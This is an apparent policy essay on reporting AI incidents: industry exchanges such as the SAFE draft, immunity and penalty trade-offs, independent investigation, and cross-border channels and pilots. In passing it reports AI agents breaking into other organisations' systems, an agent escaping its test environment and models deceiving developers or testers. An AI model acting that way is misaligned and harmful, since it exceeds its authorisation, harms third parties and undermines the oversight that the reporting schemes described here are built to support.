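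The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, would leave most near misses to voluntary exchange. In March 2025, its members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information on flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of how companies use the agreement unclear. The Forum said in a May 2026 brief that the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but the brief gives no examples.

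The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. That is plausible, but a developer might equally treat telling its competitors as a substitute for telling the victim. The syringe supplier isn't a Forum member, so it would hear nothing. A law could say that sharing information with other developers neither creates nor satisfies a duty to report.

Outside researchers lack legal protection when they test AI systems, and no organisation exists to pass their findings to everyone affected, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). The paper offers developers legal wording to protect good-faith research and recommends a central body to sort reports of flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a model used by five products shouldn't have to report it separately for each one.

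Whoever receives reports has to sort them, and most will probably describe events that did no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Sorting reports by type is also difficult. Wei and Heim define safety as protecting outsiders from an AI system, and security as protecting the system from outsiders. The break-in is a safety incident for the developer and a security incident for the supplier, so both teams need the report.

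A single entry point for reports would help, because the supplier may not know whether it has seen a crime, a data breach or an AI failure. The US Coast Guard runs one for pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each report to the right agency. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

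### SAFE's deadlines and evidence list

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that the Linux Foundation runs, published the most detailed timetable in its draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had formed on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the draft's contributors came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members.

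Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft under which members would report when an AI system gets into another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a mistaken belief that the target was a simulation doesn't remove the duty to report. This avoids the kind of dispute likely to arise under California's law over whether an agent deceived its developer.

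| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the fix |

OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. Counting from that date, SAFE's confidential report would have been due on 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI told the Australian government. OpenAI still hasn't committed to a deadline. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in October that the company contacts affected organisations immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*), which would leave OpenAI to decide when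 it was confident.

SAFE's 30-day deadline also has a loophole. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer could nearly always find a constraint that applies.

The draft also lists nine categories of evidence for members to preserve, including prompts, tool calls, agents' identities and permissions, and human approvals. This is much closer to an authorisation record than the OECD's reporting form, which has no field for who permitted an action. Keeping such records seems feasible for heavily used agents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Uber gave the alliance a tool that reconstructs the chain of events behind an agent's actions, and that Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

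TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an unsigned newsletter item, raises the concern that an event without this evidence may never count as an incident. SAFE could avoid this problem by accepting incomplete reports and treating a missing record as a finding.

Collecting the evidence is also risky, because prompts, attack methods and credentials from a hundred companies would be well worth stealing. The syringe supplier's case could be handled more safely if the developer kept the files and sent only a hash of them with its first report. The hash would expose any later change to the files, but not anything the developer had left out.

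### Candour without immunity

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system, and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. Aviation treats reports and recordings separately, with a penalty waiver for pilots who report to NASA and limits on what courts can do with cockpit recordings. SAFE asks companies for both reports and recordings but offers neither protection.

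TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* describes the legal risk. The draft says regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, so a lawyer for the syringe supplier could ask a court for the logs the developer had preserved for SAFE. TinyFish expects companies to respond by keeping quiet. They might also keep fewer records, since Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately document less when they fear litigation.

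SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA to receive reports. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, points out that NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. Under the SAFE draft, governments would be "non-controlling observers" of a system built around its participating organisations. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings, but the companies that would send reports also wrote the first rules.

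These criticisms are partly unfair to SAFE. A private exchange can't waive a government's fine or stop a court from ordering disclosure, so its drafters could not have offered immunity, which would have to come from legislators. The alliance's members could still agree by contract not to use each other's reports in lawsuits, and to have an outside organisation hold the reports and remove names before anyone else saw them.

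NASA's protection is also narrower than the critics make it sound, because the FAA's waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An agent breaking into another company's servers is more like an accident than like a pilot drifting off an assigned altitude. A faithful copy of NASA's system would therefore have protected a developer that reported a near miss, but probably not OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

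The alliance is counting on the habit in cybersecurity of sharing information about threats, but that habit may not carry over. A company that shares threat information is usually describing someone else's attack on it, whereas a SAFE member would be admitting that its own agent had attacked somebody. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protected companies from some lawsuits over sharing threat information.

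Membership is the more immediate weakness, because adding hundreds of members won't help much if the developers with the most to report don't join. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. Asked whether the alliance was only symbolic, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said its success depended on its participants and pointed to how many there already were. When asked why OpenAI was missing, he said hundreds of companies were still waiting for approval.

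### How much protection to give

A company that discovers its own failure can compare what happens if it reports with what happens if it stays silent. Let *R* be the penalty after a prompt report, *F* the penalty for concealment, and *p* the chance that someone finds out anyway. Looking only at penalties, reporting is cheaper when:

```
R < p × F
```

If the penalty for concealing a failure is $1 million, the maximum for a violation in California, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected cost of concealment is $100,000. The penalty after reporting has to be below that amount for reporting to cost less. If better logs and regular audits raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the penalty after reporting can be anything below $500,000. A government that enforces record-keeping can therefore reduce penalties by less and still give a financial reason to report.

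Bad publicity often costs a company more than a fine. If the publicity from a report would lose it $2 million in sales, reporting may still cost more than staying silent, even if the fine is waived entirely. This is a reason to keep some reports confidential, and to doubt that a safe harbour alone will make companies report candidly.

Full immunity would reduce the fear of reporting the most, but it could also excuse negligence, since a developer that had skipped basic precautions would pay no more than one that had taken every care. If the immunity extended to private claims, the syringe supplier would have to pay for its own repairs. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A law would have to specify whether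 the protection covers only the act of reporting or the incident as well.

Reduced penalties still give companies some incentive to prevent failures, and they work best if companies can predict the reduction. A rule that halves the fine for a complete report within 72 hours is more persuasive than a regulator's promise to consider cooperation. The reduction should not apply to deliberate misconduct, or to a company that reports the same fault again without having fixed it.

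The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 takes a different approach, protecting the report but not the facts behind it. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't use that analysis against the hospital. The Act doesn't protect the patient's original medical records, so the patient's lawyer can still seek them.

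In the break-in case, this rule would keep the developer's analysis of its own mistakes out of court but leave the agent's original log available to the supplier. It should encourage reporting to some extent. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, although they may not act as they said. A developer could abuse the rule by putting every awkward document into the report and calling it protected. The law could prevent this by protecting only material created after work on the report began.

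Victims also can't ask for a log if they don't know that anything happened. The report should therefore be protected only if the developer has told the supplier about the break-in.

A reasonable policy would grant immunity from fines for most near misses, reduce penalties for prompt reports of actual harm, and protect the analysis in both cases. Nobody knows how AI companies would respond, so GovAI is right to recommend a pilot. The government could judge the pilot partly by how many of the incidents that later came to light in other ways had already been reported by companies.

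The engineer who found the break-in needs separate protection, because a developer that receives a waiver can still fire the engineer. Wei and Heim found that fear of reprisals persists even in anonymous systems, so a rule against retaliation is probably necessary as well as a confidential channel.

### Who should investigate

If no one else investigates, the developer investigates itself. It has the logs, the model and the people who understand both, and it can start immediately. But it also has reasons to stop before it finds something embarrassing. Inviting outsiders, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research, is an improvement, but the company still decides whom to invite and what to ask them.

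A regulator can demand documents, but it may have approved the safeguards that failed, and a company facing a fine will answer its questions through lawyers. Dixon and Frase therefore want an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses, and notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation.

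The obvious model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory authority and lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim say companies are more willing to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident. An AI agency would also need technical experts, many of whom work for developers. They could help interpret a model's behaviour, as an aircraft manufacturer's engineers help explain a crash, while the agency's own staff wrote the findings.

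Such an agency would be most useful when different organisations each hold part of the evidence. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source of the July break-in only after comparing their records, which both were willing to do. In the Irish case, the supplier's log shows an unknown visitor, and the developer's log shows an agent that went somewhere it shouldn't have. An agency with the power to demand both logs could match them even if the developer refused to help.

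It could not do this for every report, so it would have to choose. Incidents where the developer holds nearly all the evidence seem a good place to start, since nobody else can check the developer's account.

### Checking that a fix works

Conventional software faults usually have a patch, and engineers can often test whether it works in an afternoon. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. Suppose the developer's agent escaped in one of every 500 test runs. After a change to the model, the developer runs it another 500 times without an escape. Even if the change had done nothing, there would be a 37% chance of that result:

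```
(1 − 1/500)^500 ≈ 0.37
```

About 1,500 clean runs would be needed to bring that chance below 5%, so a statement in SAFE's 90-day update that the problem "has not recurred" would mean little without the number of runs. A restriction on the agent's network access would be easier to verify, because a tester can try to get past it, but it would not make the agent less likely to look for another way out.

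GovAI wants someone to check whether developers carry out their plans. SAFE could ask its members for updates, but a regulator would have to enforce the plans. This suggests that an independent body should recommend changes and a regulator should decide which to require.

### Publishing lessons without helping rivals or attackers

In CircleID, Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public. Exceptions should be narrow, documented, reviewable and limited in time. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out specific dangers, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether publication is safe, because it might confuse danger to the public with damage to its reputation.

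Publishing a report can be dangerous, because an account of how the agent got into the supplier's website also shows how to get into others that run the same software. Under its *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI reports flaws privately to whoever maintains the software and avoids public trackers by default, which gives the maintainer time to issue a patch before the flaw becomes widely known.

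Delaying disclosure until there is a fix works less well for a flaw in a model's behaviour, because there may never be a complete one. The flaw could stay secret for years while other developers repeated the mistake. OpenAI seems to accept this for some of its own failures. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that the company now publishes accounts of misaligned behaviour even when it hasn't fully mitigated it.

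Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train a model. Redacting the report can usually protect them, since another company can learn that an agent found an open connection without seeing the developer's training method. But an outside reviewer should be able to read the original, because a developer could otherwise remove evidence of its own carelessness.

Competition law is a concern because the companies exchanging reports are rivals. Telling one another about a dangerous fault is unlikely to hurt customers, but going on to discuss release dates or prices could. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its exchange to comply with antitrust law, and it limits what members may do with the information. A neutral recipient would lower the risk further by removing names and commercial details before passing a report on. Each company should then decide for itself how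 to respond, unless a government has approved joint action.

Much of the conflict disappears once different people receive different parts of the report. For the syringe supplier's case, the arrangement might look like this:

| Recipient | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | How the agent got in, which files it touched, what the developer doesn't yet know | At once |
| The maker of the website software | Technical details of the flaw | At once, in private |
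| The investigator | Full logs, under a duty of secrecy | On request |
| Other AI developers | Which safeguards failed, and tests for the same weakness | Once someone has checked the cause |
| The public | What happened, who was affected and what changed | By a fixed date, with any extension explained |

The supplier may not want its name in the public version. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they choose not to be. This is fair to a small company that did nothing wrong, but less suitable for a hospital or a government agency, whose patients or citizens may need to know that an AI agent has been reading its files.

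## Sharing AI incident reports between countries: existing channels and current proposals

A company can report an AI failure to its own government without anyone abroad hearing about it. Several channels could carry news of such failures across borders, but they have different purposes, and only the public databases are in regular use.

| Purpose | Channel | What it carries | Who can use it | Known use |
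|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge | AI Incident Database | Summaries of incidents with links to published accounts | Anyone can submit or search | Regular |
| Public knowledge | OECD monitor | News articles, grouped by event | Anyone can search | Regular |
| Common format | OECD reporting framework | 29 criteria for describing an incident | Any government or organisation that adopts it | Still at an early stage |
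| Regulators | Exchange under the EU's AI Act | Reports of serious incidents | National authorities and the European Commission | Probably none yet for high-risk systems |
| Technical bodies | Network of government AI institutes | Test methods and results | The member institutes | Joint tests, with no public sign of incident reports |
| Crises | US-China channel | Warnings of serious incidents | The two governments | None; still in development on 12 November 2026 |

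### Databases that depend on the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor may be the only sources available to a health official in a country with no AI regulator. The monitor uses software to collect news articles and group them by event.

Neither database is much use for early warning, because somebody usually has to make a failure public first. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, but the prime minister did not announce it until late September, so for three months there was no news report for either database to collect.

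The OECD's 2025 reporting framework is a form that would make accounts from different countries easier to compare, but no government has to fill it in or send it to anyone. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, considers coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now for frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. One of his examples was an incident reporting framework that the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, is still developing.

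### Regulators and testing institutes

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority that learns of a serious incident must immediately notify the European Commission. The notification uses the procedure that EU countries already follow to warn one another about dangerous products. If a hiring system in Spain rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, for example, regulators in the other 26 EU countries could soon hear about it. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so probably no authority has yet sent such a notification.

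The EU can also share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries, but Article 78 requires an arrangement with the other country to protect that information. An EU member that wanted to exchange incident reports with Singapore or Canada might have to negotiate one first.

Government institutes that test AI models have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The institutes compare test methods and have run tests together. Their staff could understand a report about a model that deceives its testers, which an ordinary product-safety office might not. However, they can share only what they hear about, and Australia's institute learned of the Medicare break-in nine days after OpenAI's email.

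### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also agreed to hold a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence". The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports.

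Later reports can make the channel sound more advanced than it is. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, covers a speech on 10 November in which the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

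Specialists have suggested which incidents might trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This higher threshold would probably have excluded the Medicare break-in. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both countries' leaders should quickly be told of an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

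Triolo also says that each government would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law that clearly requires this for agents that break out of their test environments. If an American company's agent got into a hospital network in Shanghai, the company might spend weeks checking the facts before telling anyone, as OpenAI did in the Australian case, and the White House would have nothing to pass on during that time.

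A channel also needs someone to answer at the other end. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks that an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. A channel between technical staff might be more reliable than one between ministers, because staff could pass on a warning without making a political gesture.

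### The September call and its signatories

Other countries had begun a broader effort four days before the White House announcement. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a two-page appeal during the UN General Assembly. In the text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders make three requests:

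1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents".
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

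The reporting clause does not mention near misses, and the leaders did not specify who would report to whom or how soon. Hindustan Times noted that the call is not binding and does not set up an agency.

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the appeal, though news reports disagree about the number of countries. The original text has 22 names, but both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, on the Romanian site DCNews, seems to have reached 22 states by counting each name as a state.

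The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reported at the end of October that leaders of 11 more countries had endorsed the call, including France, Switzerland and Sierra Leone. Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, gives a matching total of 31 countries and the EU in *前沿AI具风险 黄循财总理建议各国开展事故通报试点计划*. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* counts 21 countries and nine later ones, probably because it includes the Commission as a country and used an earlier version of the list. Neither the United States nor China had signed.

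### Singapore's proposed pilot

Stubb and Støre hosted an online meeting of 22 countries and the Commission on 28 October. There, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small trial of incident reporting. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* describes his plan, under which interested countries would:

1. agree on a common set of incident categories
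2. agree on what information to share about each incident
3. explore how to collect and exchange that information securely
4. test what works, identify the practical difficulties and build confidence before considering a wider framework

Participation would be voluntary. Wong wants small groups of countries from different regions to take the lead, and would rather not begin with an "elaborate new international architecture". He also wants the pilot to include near misses that governments, businesses and other users encounter. He said that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from developers, and that users' near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements.

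Countries should be able to agree on categories fairly quickly, though they would have to decide whether to count a near miss as an incident or, as the OECD does, as a hazard. They could start with the OECD's criteria for what information to share. They would need to make the model's name and version mandatory where the reporter knows them, and add a field for who authorised the action and within what limits.

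Secure exchange is harder. If 22 countries each made a separate arrangement with every other, they would need 231 arrangements:

```
22 × 21 / 2 = 231
```

With one shared system, the countries would need only 22 connections, but an attacker who broke into it would have access to every country's reports. As a compromise, each country could keep the full report at home and send only a short summary and a contact to the shared system.

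The trial also needs a measure of success, and none of the accounts of Wong's speech includes one. Measuring how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it, and how often that person changes something as a result, would be more useful than counting reports. The participants could send a few harmless test warnings to find out.

The pilot was still a suggestion after the meeting. Stubb and Støre then issued a joint statement which, according to Lianhe Zaobao's summary, described the leaders' discussions but no decision to start the pilot. By mid-November, there was no public sign that any group of countries had adopted it.

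### The Paris declaration

Twelve days after the online meeting, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and online. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The signatories say there is an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in areas including incident reporting.

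*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, summarises the commitments on incidents. The signatories will strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents, including cybersecurity incidents and possible loss of control, and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers.

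OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed the declaration, so the signatories include both the developer and the victim of the July break-in. Those companies often know about a failure before any government does, which gives the declaration an advantage over the September call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable and no penalties for breaking the commitments.

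### A near miss in Dublin

Suppose a clerk at a Dublin hospital asks an AI agent to remove duplicate bookings from the appointment system. The agent cancels 140 chemotherapy sessions because each patient has several with the same name. A nurse notices within 20 minutes and restores them, so nobody misses treatment. An American company built the model, which runs in a data centre in Finland, and a hospital in Singapore uses the same product.

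The AI Act would probably not require anyone to report this, since it led to none of the harms the Act lists and scheduling software is unlikely to count as high-risk. The table shows who would learn of it today and who would if Ireland, Finland and Singapore had joined the pilot but the United States had not.

| Who | Today | Under the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Irish authorities | Perhaps through the hospital's ordinary patient-safety reports | Yes, if the hospital sends a report to the Irish contact |
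| The American provider | If the hospital complains | The same, unless the provider joins or a participant passes on the report |
| The US government | Probably not | Probably not |
| The Finnish government | No | Yes, as a participant |
| The hospital in Singapore | No | Yes, if Singapore's government passes on the warning |
| The public | If a journalist hears of it | If the participants publish a summary |

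Finland would learn of the near miss because it takes part in the pilot. It would learn little from hosting the model, since the data centre's operator normally sees only how much computing power its customer uses. The logs might be on Finnish servers but under the American provider's control, so an Irish investigator would probably have to ask the provider for them.

Of the parties in the table, only the provider can correct the fault for every customer, but reports shared in the pilot would not automatically reach it. Wong spoke of "interested parties" as well as countries, so companies might be able to take part. If they can't, the participants would need a rule that someone always tells the provider.

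The Dublin hospital may also not know which model it was using. It bought a scheduling product, which the seller may have built on another company's model. If the report named only the product, a hospital in Singapore that used the same model under a different brand would not know that the warning applied to it.

The main benefit of pooling is that countries can notice patterns that none of them would see alone. Suppose the scheduling fault causes near misses at random, at an average rate of one every six months in each country, and officials investigate once they have three similar reports in a quarter. The chances of that happening in a given quarter would be:

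| Who looks at the reports | Average reports per quarter | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 22 countries together, all near misses reported | 11 | 99.9% |
| 22 countries together, one near miss in five reported | 2.2 | 38% |

Even if hospitals reported only a fifth of the near misses, the 22 countries together would be much more likely to notice the fault than one country that received every report. The calculation assumes that officials recognise the reports as similar, which depends on the shared categories and the model's name.

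### Four ways to organise the exchange

Wong's voluntary group is the most modest of the designs under discussion. The others would require more of governments or cover different failures.

| Design | What governments would agree to do | Where it would help most | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small voluntary group | Exchange the reports they choose to share | Faults that users notice | Failures inside companies that stay silent |
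| Notification treaty | Warn affected countries about listed events | Severe failures that spread quickly | Near misses, unless the treaty lists them |
| UN-linked institution | Support a body that sets standards and checks compliance | Common rules and verification | Anything urgent in the years before it opened |
| Military incidents agreement | Follow rules of conduct and exchange information on encounters | Drones and uncrewed ships | Failures of civilian AI |

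Countries adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl, so they can agree on a treaty quickly after a disaster. An AI notification treaty would take longer to write if governments had to define loss of control, so it could start with events that are easier to recognise, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an agent's unauthorised entry into a foreign government's systems. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined.

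**A UN-linked institution.** Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to DCNews. He wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN's role. Støre would also like the G7 and G20 to take it up, and Britain intends to give AI a prominent place when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technological stability" body to help set rules. Such an institution could do much more than pass on reports, including checking some of them, but governments can start exchanging warnings before it exists.

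In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the security researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. They based the idea on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to use signals when manoeuvring close together. They also exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés and met every year to review the agreement.

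The agreement did not require either side to reduce its navy or disclose how its ships worked. Similarly, Horowitz and Scharre's version could set rules for how an uncrewed ship behaves near another country's vessel, so that a software error looks less like an attack. It would not have applied to the break-ins of 2026, in which civilian agents entered computer systems without showing whose they were. But the direct contact between specialists and the annual review would be worth copying in a civilian scheme.

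### Finding the right person to call

All four designs need a reliable list of people to contact, and the UN already has one for cyber incidents. In May 2024 it opened a global directory in which each participating country names a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Participation is voluntary, and more than 100 countries have joined. UN staff regularly send test messages to check that the contacts respond.

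The directory lists contacts and does not carry reports. If malicious traffic from another country's servers hits a power company, an official can look up whom to ask before accusing that country of an attack. Governments don't normally publish the messages they exchange through these contacts, so outsiders can't tell how often anyone uses the directory or whether it has prevented a misunderstanding.

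The UN directory of national contacts is an encouraging precedent because countries agreed to it by consensus in a group open to every member state, including the United States, China and Russia. Adding an AI contact for each country would cost very little. These contacts would help if the American and Australian governments needed to discuss another Medicare break-in, but companies can't use the directory, so a developer would still need another way to send its first warning.

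### Whether reporting can work without the United States and China

The countries pressing for global safeguards mostly use AI developed elsewhere, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on interviews by *The Wall Street Journal*. Many analysts told the newspaper that a global standards body would have little effect without American and Chinese support. In September, President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the next day that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI with new global governance structures.

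This is a serious problem for a treaty or a UN institution, but less so for Wong's pilot, because users can report failures of American and Chinese models without either government's permission. A group of 22 countries could learn a lot about how those models fail in hospitals, banks and ministries, but little about cases where a model deceived its developer during testing, which may be the most important failures. The companies that signed the Paris declaration could volunteer that information, but they are not required to.

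The US government also seems more opposed to global institutions than to exchanging warnings. It has agreed to a channel with China, and ABC Color reports that the US treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting. The US might therefore accept a technical arrangement for warning other countries if it didn't involve a new regulator. The clearest sign of China's interest so far is its channel with the US. If both governments agree on a threshold for warning each other, other countries could ask to receive the same warnings.

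### Secrets, rivals and sanctions

A detailed report can reveal how to attack a system. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to tell a government ministry about software flaws within 48 hours of discovering them. Microsoft has argued that this probably helped China's state hackers. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use. Officials in either country would therefore have reason to worry about how the other might use a report.

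Different people can receive different parts of a report shared between countries, as with reports inside one country. A hospital in Singapore needs to know that the agent may delete repeat appointments and how to switch off that function, but only the provider needs the text that triggers the fault.

A government might also use a report to justify banning a rival country's products, as governments did when they restricted travel after South Africa reported a new COVID-19 variant. Participants could agree not to impose sanctions based on a report alone, while keeping the right to act on evidence they find themselves. They could also withhold the company's name until it had a chance to respond, although hospitals would need the product's name sooner if patients were at risk. The group could exclude a country that broke these rules, but that would be a weak threat against a country with a large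 market, so companies with a lot to lose would probably report less than the group hoped.

### Checking what another country reports

Outsiders would need to know whether a country reported everything it should have, and whether its reports were true. A voluntary group can't establish whether a country reported everything, but it can compare accounts from different places. If hospitals in five countries described the same failure and the provider's government hadn't reported it, the other governments would know to ask about it.

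The truth of a report matters most in a crisis. Suppose the United States warned China that an American agent had accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would have to consider whether the claim of an accident was a cover for spying. A record of the agent's task and limits could support the American account, especially if the developer had given an outside witness a hash of that record before the incident. China could then confirm that the record predated the incident, although an intelligence service could still have prepared an innocent-looking task in advance.

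The warning would be useful even if China did not believe the explanation. It could include the addresses the agent had used and the accounts it had entered, and the power company could check both against its own logs. The United States could also stop the agent, which China could confirm by watching the traffic end.

### Countries without AI developers

Kenya, Moldova and South Africa signed the September call, but none of them has a leading frontier developer. If countries received reports only in proportion to the number they sent, these three might get very few. They would also have less influence over which incidents counted as serious.

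But they have useful information to contribute. A fault that appears only when people write in Swahili would probably show up in Nairobi before anyone noticed it in San Francisco, and a local clinic could report it without any access to the model. This is another reason to include users' near misses, as Wong suggests.

Receiving warnings takes staff, and a small health ministry may have nobody who can judge whether a fault in an American scheduling product affects its clinics. The September call includes a request that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and expertise, but doesn't specify who would pay. Neighbouring countries could share one technical office, and richer participants could fund translation and training. Warnings should go to every country where people use the product, even if that country has sent no reports. The provider would have to list those countries.
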